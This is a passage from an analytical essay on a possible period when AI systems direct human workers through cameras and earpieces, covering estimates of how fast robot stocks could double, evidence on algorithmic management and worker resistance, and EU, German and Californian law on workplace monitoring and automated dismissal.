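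Egolab also offered factories a free report on their workers' efficiency in return for access. According to one sample report, workers spent 51% of their idle time socialising. The report also identified the camera near which they had gathered. The same recordings could help managers supervise workers and later help laboratories replace them. This monitoring is close to what an AI directing human labour would do, except that Egolab's software reported to managers and gave the workers no instructions.

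The workers resisted. They complained that the hot devices gave them headaches, and they took them off to go to the toilet and did not put them back on. A manager said that nobody had worn the camera for a full eight-hour shift, and the trial ended after two weeks. The practice continued elsewhere, and in October *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reported on Indian factory workers with head cameras.

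Workers' resistance would matter most for the skills that are hardest to automate. AFP (2026) reports that some of the 2,000 contributors to one Indian supplier of recordings wear motion sensors on their wrists, hands and legs. These sensors track how people move but not what they feel. To learn how a fitter finds a loose connector behind a panel, a company would need gloves that measure force, or a fitter willing to explain what she feels. She would have little reason to explain it if she would lose her job as a result.

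## How long the phase would last, and what the estimates assume

The phase of AI-directed labour would begin when AI systems could plan and supervise most physical work, and end when there were enough capable machines to do that work without people. If, for example, AI could direct the work from 2032 and there were enough machines by 2040, the phase would last eight years.

When the phase starts and how long it lasts are separate forecasts, but the length depends partly on the start date. If AI could not direct the work until 2045, robots would probably be much more common by then, so the phase would be shorter.

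Most of the published calculations estimate the robot doubling time, which is how long a stock of robots and the machines that make them takes to double. This helps to predict how quickly the phase would end once capable robots exist, but not when engineers will develop them.

### Two estimates of the robot doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could multiply with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control them. The method they trust more calculates how long American manufacturing would take to reproduce its own buildings and equipment. In 2022 the sector had about $5.4 trillion of these and added $2.6 trillion of value. If all its output had gone into new buildings and equipment, it would have needed 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 2.1 years, to match what it already had.

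The note mistakenly gives both national figures in billions instead of trillions, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Its summary table also inverts the ratios, which would mean that more productive factories take longer to double. The worked examples in the text have them the right way round.

Forethought then adjusts the 2.1-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the estimate slightly. Human labour accounts for roughly half the cost of making equipment, but Forethought expects robots to be cheaper and round-the-clock production to more than offset this. Finally, good AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between about six months and a year, so Forethought settles on roughly a year or less.

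The last adjustment accounts for most of the difference and has the weakest support. It scales down the sixfold gain in output per worker, which is far larger than any gain found in experiments. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder expects much less from better management. He reports that a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one, and assumes that AI could close a third of that gap. That gain of about 17% would cut the 2.1 years only to 1.8.

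Compounding is a more dependable reason to shorten the estimate, because new machines can start making more machines long before the whole stock has doubled. If owners reinvest continuously, the stock grows at 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 48%, a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.48, or about 1.4 years. But the ratio leaves out the mines, power stations and construction equipment that factories depend on, which would also have to double.

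Forethought's other method is to work out how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would work three times as many hours, and if AI made it twice as productive per hour as an average worker, it would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

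Davidson and Hadshar consider five months too short. The price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every two years, the factories would have to double too, so the robots' earnings would have to cover the factory costs five times as fast. Suppose factory costs make up half of a robot's $100,000 price. The robot would then have to earn $50,000 plus five times $50,000, or $300,000, in two years. It would earn $480,000, so a two-year doubling is affordable. On these figures, the shortest affordable doubling time is about 19 months.

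Building quickly also costs more, and a five-month doubling time would require building a new factory within weeks, when it normally takes one to two years. These corrections raise Forethought's estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. Forethought then halves that estimate, assuming that half of a robot's price today pays for human office work that AI could do. The appendix ends with a doubling time of "a few years", although the main text gives about one year.

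Past growth has been slower. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand for them was strong.

### From one doubling to the end of the phase

Replacing people would take many doublings of the robot stock. Going from a million capable robots to a billion takes about ten doublings, or about ten years if the stock doubles once a year. But robots would probably become cheaper as factories made more of them, and Forethought expects the stock's growth rate to double after every one to five doublings.

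If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, as economy-wide costs would suggest, the ten doublings would take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125, or about 5.4 years. If it doubled after every five, they would take 7.5 years, and if it doubled after each one, two years. How fast manufacturers learn matters about as much as how long the first doubling takes. Forethought's only figure for robots themselves is one doubling. It comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide the raw data.

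### Binder's model of a fully automated economy

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* includes the mines and power stations in its estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an automated economy has $70 billion of machines and buildings and makes $100 billion of goods a year. Of that output, $50 billion goes to materials and energy, and $7 billion to replacing worn-out machines and buildings. The remaining $43 billion can become new machines and buildings, so the economy grows at 43 ÷ 70, or about 0.61, a year. At that rate it doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.1 years.

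Binder does this calculation for 398 American industries at once. He uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that allows the highest growth rate, g, in the equation x = Ax + Dx + gKx. Here x is a list of each industry's yearly output, A gives the materials used per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K the equipment needed. In the resulting economy, machinery accounts for 17% of output, compared with about 1% today.

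If labour cost nothing and factories kept today's hours, g would be 0.61, the same as in the invented example. Running plants around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance, raises it to 0.85. Paying for $30,000 robots and for computing lowers it to 0.79, and costlier mining and energy lower it to 0.70. Binder then adds delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which lowers g to 0.59, equivalent to a doubling time of 1.2 years.

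All these figures assume that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Binder calculates that if people consumed half of the output, the economy would double every 20 months. That is twice the ten months it would take with full reinvestment and no construction delays. With half the output consumed and the delays included, doubling would take about 28 months.

Binder also writes that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without significantly affecting growth, but his tables do not really support this. In Part 1, a tenfold rise in both costs lengthens the economy's doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's factory hours, though growth would still be very fast.

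Changing how factories work could speed up growth. Part 3 removes offices, driver's cabs and other things that exist only for human workers, and considers cheaper machines that wear out sooner. It also considers returning to old production methods. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage when labour is cheap. With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Directed workers could also use some of these methods, but the saving would be smaller, since he assumes robots and computing cost about 8% of a human wage.

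### Why the first doubling would take longer

Today's economy is a poor starting point for this kind of growth because it makes many consumer goods but few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder estimates how long it would take to change this mix.

He begins with a simplified case in which investors put a share s of national output into a separate automated sector each year. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If producing a dollar of output a year takes v dollars of equipment, the automated sector matches the original economy's output, doubling the total, after ln(1 + gv/s) ÷ g years. Because of the logarithm, this time depends only weakly on the size of the investment. The economy doubles in about five years if investors put in 13% of output, and in about twelve if they put in only 0.1%, because the sector's own growth soon outweighs what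 it receives from outside.

In the full model, a planner decides which of 71 industries to expand at each moment, without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity takes longest, since it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of equipment. It doubles in 4.3 years at today's factory hours, or 2.4 years if plants run around the clock. Realistic construction delays raise the 2.4 years to about four.

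After that, growth speeds up. If the economy reinvests at most half of its output and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, electricity doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. With 30% reinvested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Reinvesting more than about 70% makes no difference at first, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster.

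The model also gives a rough length for the human phase. With plants running around the clock and no construction delays, there are about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. A robot running all 8,760 hours of the year works as many hours as 4.4 people working 2,000 each, so 20 million robots could work as many hours as 88 million people. If manual workers make up 44% of a US workforce of roughly 160 million, there are about 70 million of them. In terms of hours alone, robots could replace them all within four years.

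The four-year estimate is closer to a minimum than a forecast. Most of the robots would work in new mines and factories, so many people would keep their old jobs for longer. Real investors would also make mistakes that the model's planner avoids. Most importantly, the model assumes that machines could do every job from the first day if somebody built them. If robots still lacked skill when AI began directing people, the research needed to fix that would add years to the estimate.

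### Converting car factories

Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* considers a faster start. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each is 135 billion kg. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg. If converted car factories could produce half that total weight in robots, they could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks this might take less than five years, given that car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War.

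Without the car factories, increasing production from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if it doubled every year. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI might make the expansion two to ten times as fast as past ones.

Binder's results seem to contradict this. When he lets the planner dismantle existing buildings and machines and reuse the parts, the electricity supply doubles at most a few months sooner. Much of the existing stock is housing, which is of little use for building factories, and most of the rest makes things that people still need. Both claims could be right, though, because car factories could greatly increase the number of robots without adding much to the electricity supply. People would have to go without new cars while the factories made robots.

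Weight is a weak guide to how hard something is to make. One of Todd's readers objected that a car is a fairly simple product that tolerates small errors, while a robot needs many precise joints that each have to be calibrated. The reader compared robots to medical robots and chip-making equipment, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. They also pointed out that a shortage of parts often stops a factory that is otherwise ready to run. Todd had asked for better information about manufacturing and acknowledged that a particular sensor might run short.

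Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* addresses this problem more directly. Binder reports that it examined the supply of components and found that factories might plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. Production of established types of robot had doubled every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, humanoid production would take another five to ten years to reach a billion a year. This is slower than Todd's estimate of five years but much faster than the reader's estimate of 20 years for mass production to begin.

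### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from Binder's economy with $30,000 robots and plants that run around the clock on today's mix of fuels. This economy reinvests everything, has no construction delays beyond those already reflected in today's costs, and doubles in 0.9 years. Each row changes one assumption. The short energy payback in the third row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*, in which Binder designs a solar power system for rapid growth.

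| Assumption | Favourable value | Unfavourable value | Doubling time with the unfavourable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output reinvested | 100%, the maximum; Binder expects competition to keep the share high | 20%, roughly today's share | 4.4 years |
| Construction time | Three to six months for a building, which Binder thinks robot crews could achieve | Average waits of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the slowest case Binder tests | 1.5 years |
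| Energy payback of solar panels | 10 days, for Binder's short-lived design | 1.6 years, his figure for today's solar power | 1.5 years |
| Materials | 1.5 to 3 times as much equipment for metal mining, which Binder considers realistic | Ten times as much for all mining, oil and gas, an extreme case he tests | 2.2 years |
| Adoption speed | A few years at worst, according to Binder | Many years, as Lee expects from experience with robots | 0.9 years, but growth starts later |
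| Robot reliability | Three years of continuous work, which Todd assumes | A breakdown every week, which Lee fears | 1.5 years if robots and computing cost ten times as much |

The reinvestment rate has the largest effect on the estimates. An economy that reinvests a fifth of its output takes about five times as long to double as one that reinvests all of it. The difference is smaller during the first doubling, when a shortage of machine-making capacity holds growth back anyway. In Part 2, electricity doubles in under six years at a 20% reinvestment rate, compared with 2.4 years at the highest rates.

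One reader of Part 1 asked who would buy all the goods, or need a new car every other day, if the economy doubled every month. Others replied that factories can keep building factories without consumers, and that rival states might do so in an arms race. The first reader thought this was no longer a normal extension of today's economy. Binder's own argument also relies on rivalry. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the other's output after two years.

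Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. Part 3 shows this with an economy that would grow at rate k if new machines started work immediately. With a delay of τ years, the growth rate g satisfies g = k × e^(−gτ). If k is 1 and the delay is two years, g is 0.43. Doubling the machines' productivity, so that k is 2, raises g only to 0.60. Better factories would therefore raise growth much less if each one still took years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

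The energy needed to make solar panels limits how fast a solar economy can grow. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce enough energy to make another. This is its energy payback time. Binder calculates that today's solar power takes about 1.6 years to produce as much energy as went into it and its supply chain. He thinks a system with very thin panels, built to last one year instead of 25, could do this in about ten days, even counting the energy used to make its storage and 1,000 km of transmission lines.

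This design requires a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, so 1.6 years is a better guide to the early part of the transition. Even the slower figure may be optimistic, because the solar row in the table allows for only four hours of battery storage. When a reader objected that this was far too little for a reliable supply, Binder agreed and pointed to his later work on power.

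Oil is the clearest material problem. Binder estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's oil reserves, so the economy would have to switch to electricity or make liquid fuels from coal and gas. Costlier metals would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02. His fast solar design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, which is between two and three doublings of the world's present power supply. He thinks producers could take iodine from seawater and find designs that do not need caesium. Neither problem is likely to keep people at work for long, since AI systems would direct human labour mostly during the first few doublings.

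Chips may be a more immediate constraint. A reader of Part 1 suggested that factories for the most advanced chips, which are complex and take years to build, could hold everything else back. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment needed, and that the economy could make up for long waits by building more factories. He added that he had not studied the question in detail. His industry data combine chips with other products, so they could easily fail to show such a bottleneck.

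Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Ignoring such a delay is reasonable when predicting the date of an industrial boom, but not when predicting how long people would work under AI direction. If firms could give workers earpieces immediately but took three years longer than expected to install robots, a five-year phase would last eight years.

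Lee is cautious because robots that already work can take years to spread. Six years after he wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, the company had grown a great deal, but its robots were still far from common. He suspects that repairs, human supervision and thin profits slowed their spread. Waymo's cars now drive themselves, but he expects it to take years before most taxis do, partly because getting approvals and building factories takes time.

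Wear could also slow or even stop growth in the number of robots. A stock that doubles every year grows at a continuous rate of 0.69 per year. If robots last three years on average, about a third fail each year, which reduces the net rate to 0.36 and lengthens the doubling time to 1.9 years. If they last only 18 months, failures almost cancel out production. The effect on Binder's whole economy is smaller, because robots are only a small part of its equipment.

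### When the phase might start and end

Forecasts of when the phase will end differ by decades. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be self-sufficient, with no need for human labour, within ten years. Lee thinks the chance of this happening within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

Lee's dates are late mainly because he thinks a robot prototype with all the necessary abilities is a long way off. He thinks it would then take 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Starting from 10,000 robots, this requires 13 to 17 doublings of 7 to 18 months each. That range includes Epoch AI's 10 to 16 months, so he does not expect production to grow unusually slowly. If production then took 10 to 20 years, his median of 50 years would put the prototype 30 to 40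 years away.

Cotra asked Lee whether they should simply extrapolate if production of good enough robots were doubling every year. If today's humanoids are good enough and factories make 10,000 of them a year, yearly doubling would bring production to about 10 million a year in a decade, with about 20 million made in total. That could be enough for a small AI economy, though not for all of modern industry. Lee replied that manufacturing growth is predictable once it has begun, but that it is hard to know when robots will become reliable enough. He compared this with Waymo's software, which handled 99% of cases ten years ago and proved very hard to improve to 99.99%.

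Lee and Cotra differ less about when the phase would start. Lee thinks AI could run a society by using cameras and earpieces to direct people "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. According to Cotra, he had also written that he would not be surprised if AI had the mental abilities needed for self-sufficiency within ten years. If that happened and his median estimate for robots were right, people could work under AI direction for about 40 years. Cotra expects companies to automate office work and physical work in parallel, which suggests a much shorter phase, although she does not estimate its length.

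Dates for AGI are just as uncertain. In August 2026 Binder wrote that current systems were not close to it and that nobody knew whether it would arrive in 2030 or 2050. The phase could start before AGI. But if firms waited for AGI, and robots that could do the work were available but scarce, Binder's four years would mean the phase ended no earlier than about 2034 with AGI in 2030, or about 2054 with AGI in 2050.

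### Possible growth and likely growth

Growth is far slower in other economic models. RAND, an American research organisation, compared an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. In its model, the second economy is three times as large as the first by 2045. To reach that size over 20 years, it needs to grow only about 5.6% a year faster than the first, whereas an economy that doubled every year would triple in 19 months. The economists Jones and Tonetti base their simulations on automation's contribution to American growth over the past 70 years, and find that tasks machines still cannot do hold growth back.

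The history of gradual automation may be a poor guide to a world in which AI can do nearly everything. But Binder's calculation starts when machines can already do all the work, so it leaves out the slow progress towards that point. He acknowledges in Part 1 that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

The complaint that the analysis in Moorhouse's interview with Binder shows what is possible but not how likely it is therefore also applies to Forethought's and Todd's figures. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, a 50% chance that robots would then be reliable enough, and a 50% chance that investors and governments would go ahead if they were. The chance of all three is 15%, and a more careful calculation of the doubling time would not change that.

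The other 85% would include many futures in which people still worked under AI direction. If AI could manage a building site but nobody could make a durable robot hand, it would make sense for firms to direct workers through earpieces. Firms would have little reason to expect a replacement for those workers, so the phase would have no clear end.

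## Whether workers and governments would accept it

The timelines mostly assume that people would follow an AI's instructions and that governments would allow this. Davidson and Hadshar assume neither. Forethought's note says that higher productivity might come with a loss of freedom, and claims only that AI direction will be possible, not that it would be good. When Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and an AI told them exactly what to do, Lee said he didn't think people would put up with it and hoped they wouldn't.

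Constant AI instruction has no track record in a large workforce, but many employers already use software for parts of it.

### How widely employers use such software

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 middle managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). It asked whether their firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The table gives the shares that did, as reported in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

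| | Any tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures are high partly because the definition is broad enough to include a program that schedules shifts, whether or not it uses AI. They show that firms are used to using software for some management tasks, which is much less than having an AI direct workers' every movement.

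Managers mostly liked the tools, and 60% thought their own decisions had improved. But nearly two-thirds of those who used them had at least one concern. The most common were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), inability to follow the software's logic (27%) and too little protection of workers' health (27%). Among firms without such tools, cost was the main obstacle in every country, and staff resistance came second everywhere except the United States.

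Workers may see direction by AI differently from their managers, although *Using AI in the workplace* (2024) reports that both workers and firms were generally positive about AI's effect on productivity in an OECD survey of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance. The OECD's *AI and work* adds that workers fared better where employers trained and consulted them. Most of these people used AI as a tool and did not take orders from it. People who work through apps are closer to taking orders from AI, and more than 40% of them reported intrusive surveillance, little autonomy and game-like incentives in a Eurofound study cited by Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

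### Stress, injuries and people leaving

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White, Tomczak and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples covering 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and a small increase in stress (a correlation of 0.11). Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was open and not very invasive. An AI that used its recordings to give advice might raise performance where monitoring alone did not, but it would also watch people far more closely than most of the systems in these studies.

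Amazon's warehouses are the best-known workplaces where software sets and tracks the pace of physical work. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that the warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and blamed the pace. Amazon rejected the report as selective and out of date. In *Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023), a survey of 1,484 of the company's American warehouse workers, 41% said they had been injured while working there, although injured workers may have been more willing to answer.

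Many people also leave. *The Amazon That Customers Don't See*, a *New York Times* investigation by Jodi Kantor, Karen Weise and Grace Ashford (2021), put turnover among Amazon's hourly staff at about 150% a year before the pandemic. At that rate, a company hires as many people as its whole hourly workforce every eight months. It can sustain this only if newcomers become useful quickly, which AI instruction is meant to achieve. Better instruction could therefore give employers less reason to make the work bearable.

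High turnover also keeps a workforce inexperienced. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a study by the Technical University of Dresden in which German delivery riders had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, but about five in their first year. Riding through traffic differs from picking boxes, and none of this evidence separates the effects of the software from those of the targets that managers give it. The same system could enforce a slower pace, or stop assigning heavy boxes to a worker who had lifted enough of them.

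### Whether people would follow the instructions

Workers preferred orders from software in one experiment. Bai, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, studied pickers in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba for 15 days. Half received their lists from a machine and half from a person, but both assigned the lists by the same rule. Pickers thought the machine was fairer and worked about 16–18% faster when it assigned their lists. Since the lists did not differ, the gain must have come from how the pickers felt about the source, perhaps because a machine has no favourites.

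However, the system decided only who got which list and left the picking to the worker. People are less obedient when software tells them how to do a task. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) found that Alibaba's packers departed from the software's packing instructions for 5.8% of parcels. Sometimes they had information the software lacked, and at other times the instructions were too fiddly, so they took a bigger box. When the researchers changed the software to predict this and suggest the bigger box itself, packing those parcels took 4.5% less time. An AI might get better results by expecting some disobedience than by trying to eliminate it.

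*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman, Nakane and colleagues, 2013) compared obedience to a person and to a robot in a laboratory experiment. In it, 27 people renamed computer files for up to 80 minutes, and either a human experimenter or a small robot urged them to continue when they wanted to stop. Twelve of the 14 people with the human experimenter carried on to the end, compared with six of the 13 with the robot. The groups were very small, but almost half the people with the robot finished a pointless task that they were free to leave, even though a toy-sized robot in 2013 had little authority.

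People may also be more willing to refuse a machine on moral grounds. In four experiments with 1,701 participants, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) found that people were less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This is reassuring only when people can tell that an instruction is unethical.

Others work around the software. In 2020 Bloomberg reported that some Amazon delivery drivers near Chicago were hanging phones in trees outside the stations where orders came from, apparently so that the app would rank them as closest. A head camera would prevent this, but workers can remove the camera, as garment workers near Delhi did when they took theirs off and left them off.

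### What employers would have to pay

Workers might accept close direction if it paid well enough. Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais measured a related preference in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017) by offering applicants for American call-centre jobs different combinations of pay and conditions. The average applicant would give up 20% of her pay to avoid having an employer set her hours at a week's notice.

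If people dislike constant instruction about as much as an unpredictable rota, someone who would take $24 an hour to run her own day would want $30 (25% more) to take instructions through an earpiece. If instruction and better management raised her output by 35%, as the existing experiments loosely suggest, the employer could pay the extra and still spend about 7% less on labour for each unit produced (1.25 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.93). With a sixfold gain in output, the extra pay would hardly matter. However, many people may dislike an earpiece much more than an unpredictable rota, and some would not wear one for any wage an employer would offer.

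Whether a worker has really agreed also depends on her alternatives. A technician gives meaningful consent if she can choose between a site with earpieces and one without. A former insurance clerk has little choice if AI has replaced the office jobs and every local site uses the same system. European data regulators already reason this way about personal data. They think employees can rarely refuse an employer freely, so consent seldom makes data collection lawful. European law therefore relies mainly on limits that workers cannot waive.

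### The laws on monitoring, assignment and dismissal

Three EU laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any use of personal data. The AI Act sets different rules for different types of AI system. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through apps.

The GDPR requires employers who monitor workers to have a definite purpose and collect no more data than that purpose needs. Since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Tiredness does not count as an emotion. The European Union's platform law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), goes further and bars platforms from using automated systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private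 conversations. Platforms also may not track workers who are off duty or predict whether they will join a union. California has passed a similar ban on inferring emotions, which takes effect in January 2027. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here!* notes that the ban has an exception for safety tools, whose scope is still unclear.

The law is much looser on assigning work. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Sending a warehouse picker to a particular shelf is unlikely to qualify, though cutting her shifts might. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it allocates tasks on the basis of people's behaviour or personal traits, or evaluates their performance. A planner that assigns jobs using records of how fast each worker did them would meet the first test, but software that always sends the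 nearest picker would not. Firms that use high-risk systems will have to assign a competent person to oversee them, keep the systems' logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using them. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027.

Dismissal has the strictest rules. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied Article 22 to Uber's dismissal of several drivers for alleged fraud, and found that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic. The platform law requires a person to make such decisions and gives workers the right to contest them. From July 2027, California's "No Robo Bosses Act" will forbid employers to discipline or dismiss anyone solely on the output of an automated system. If employers rely on the output "primarily", a person must confirm the decision from the underlying data or other evidence, although The National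 Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law does not define "primarily". *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, from the same publication, gives the example of software that flags a worker for chronic absence when her file shows that she is on protected leave. In that case, the employer may not use the output against her. A broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would also have covered job assignments and contractors.

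The time that employers allow for human review limits how good it can be. If an AI flags 50 people a week and a manager has an hour to check them, the manager can spend an average of 72 seconds on each case.

The platform law also has to become national law before it has much effect, because workers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Human Rights Watch noted in late November that eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft. The European Commission, which can take late governments to court, urged them to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig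 workers' status with sweeping new directive*. If most of the EU still lacks a law that governments agreed in 2024, firms could well introduce AI direction faster than legislators respond to it.

### A camera and an earpiece in a German warehouse

Suppose an online retailer in Germany gives its warehouse pickers head cameras and earpieces. An AI tells each picker which shelf to go to and how to lift the item, checks it through the camera, and reports slow workers to a manager.

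Once Germany has adopted the platform law, whether it applies will depend on how the retailer finds its pickers. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* lists four conditions a platform must meet: it provides a service at least partly at a distance by electronic means, does so at a customer's request, organises paid work as an essential part of the service, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. A retailer that employs its own pickers to send out its own goods is probably not a platform, because its customers are buying goods, not labour. An app that supplies pickers by the shift probably is one. Lawyers will argue about cases in between, and The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that the law could reach many companies outside the gig economy.

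If the app treated its pickers as self-employed, the instructions it gives them through the earpiece, even on how to bend their knees, would be strong evidence that they are employees. EU law presumes that someone is an employee where the facts show "direction and control". The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that those facts include automated monitoring, and that the platform then has to prove that the person is not an employee.

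In Germany, a retailer with its own staff would first have to negotiate with its works council, which employees elect. The council has a say over any technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, and an arbitration panel decides if the two sides cannot agree. The retailer would also have to assess the privacy risks in writing. The table gives a likely reading of the law for each step.

| Step | Likely position | Main conditions |
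|---|---|---|
| Telling a picker where to go and how to lift | Lawful | The pace must be safe |
| Filming the shelves and her hands | Lawful if the job needs it | A narrow view, no filming in breaks, quick deletion |
| Recording her conversations with colleagues | Unlawful | The microphone should work only when she speaks to the AI |
| Detecting that she is tired | Probably lawful for her safety | The result leads to rest, not discipline |
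| Detecting frustration in her voice | Unlawful | Narrow medical and safety exceptions |
| Choosing her tasks from her past speed | Lawful | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Dismissing her automatically for slowness | Unlawful | A person decides, hears the works council first and signs on paper |
| Using the film to train robots | Doubtful | A separate legal basis, since her consent may not count |

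The second row is the least certain, because authorities have disagreed even about simpler systems. In December 2023 the French data regulator fined Amazon's warehouse company, partly for measuring workers' interruptions so precisely that they might have to justify each one. Amazon contested the fine. Earlier that year, a court in Hanover had allowed Amazon to record warehouse workers' performance continuously, accepting that it needed the data to manage the flow of goods. The retailer could make the same argument more easily if the AI used the footage to guide workers and then deleted it than if it kept months of footage to rank them.

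Most of the instruction could therefore go ahead in Germany. The law would mainly stop the AI from listening to colleagues' conversations, inferring their moods and dismissing people on its own. The retailer might spend some months negotiating before it could begin.

### Whether authoritarian states would move faster

A government that faces no independent unions, courts or elections could skip those months. It could also send workers wherever a planner wanted them and hold down consumption so that more output went into new machines. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether such advantages could let authoritarian states become industrially dominant even if they lose the race to AGI.

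The idea has some historical support. Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2022), in *Regimes and industrialization*, used data on most of the world's countries over 200 years. They argue that autocratic leaders have stronger reasons than democratic leaders to build heavy industry, and more power to do so, because they depend on different social groups, face different threats and have different policy tools. They conclude that industrialisation is one of the few areas in which autocracies may have a significant advantage over democracies.

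*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and colleagues, estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run. This only partly answers the argument for autocracy, because an industrial explosion would depend on steel, power stations and machine tools, and Gerring and colleagues find that autocracies have the advantage in heavy industry. The American economy during the Second World War is a better counterexample, because a democracy moved millions of people into factories within three years, mostly through wages and government contracts.

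Compulsion also works badly when the planner needs honest answers. If an AI asks whether a bolt turned freely, a worker who expects punishment for slow work will say that it did. Cameras would catch only visible faults. Authoritarian governments also prefer not to provoke some workers. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, require platforms to protect delivery workers' pay and rest, although the government can drop such rules as easily as it can impose them.

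In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that even if the United States led in AI, most of the world's workers and factories would still be elsewhere. Competing American companies would therefore sell their AI abroad, where it might instruct German workers in German factories on how to build robots. Production and technology would then spread to many countries, and no single government's rules would determine how fast the world adopted AI direction of labour. The same trade could help authoritarian states, unless the countries with the best AI refused to sell it to them.

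The harm from a delay depends on what a country delays. If better instructions raise output by a third once, a country that adopts them two years late loses the extra output for two years and then catches up, except for any growth it would have gained by investing that output. If it starts two years late on a robot industry that doubles every year, it has a quarter of its rival's robots for as long as both keep growing at that rate. The authoritarian advantage is therefore more plausible for building factories than for directing workers, and labour law has little effect on how fast a country builds factories.

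### Who is responsible for an instruction

The managers in the OECD survey who worried about accountability mostly had software that handled schedules and targets. Accountability becomes a more pressing question when software directs a worker's physical movements. If the AI in the German warehouse told a picker to stand on the bottom shelf to reach a box, and the shelf gave way, the question would be who was accountable for the accident.

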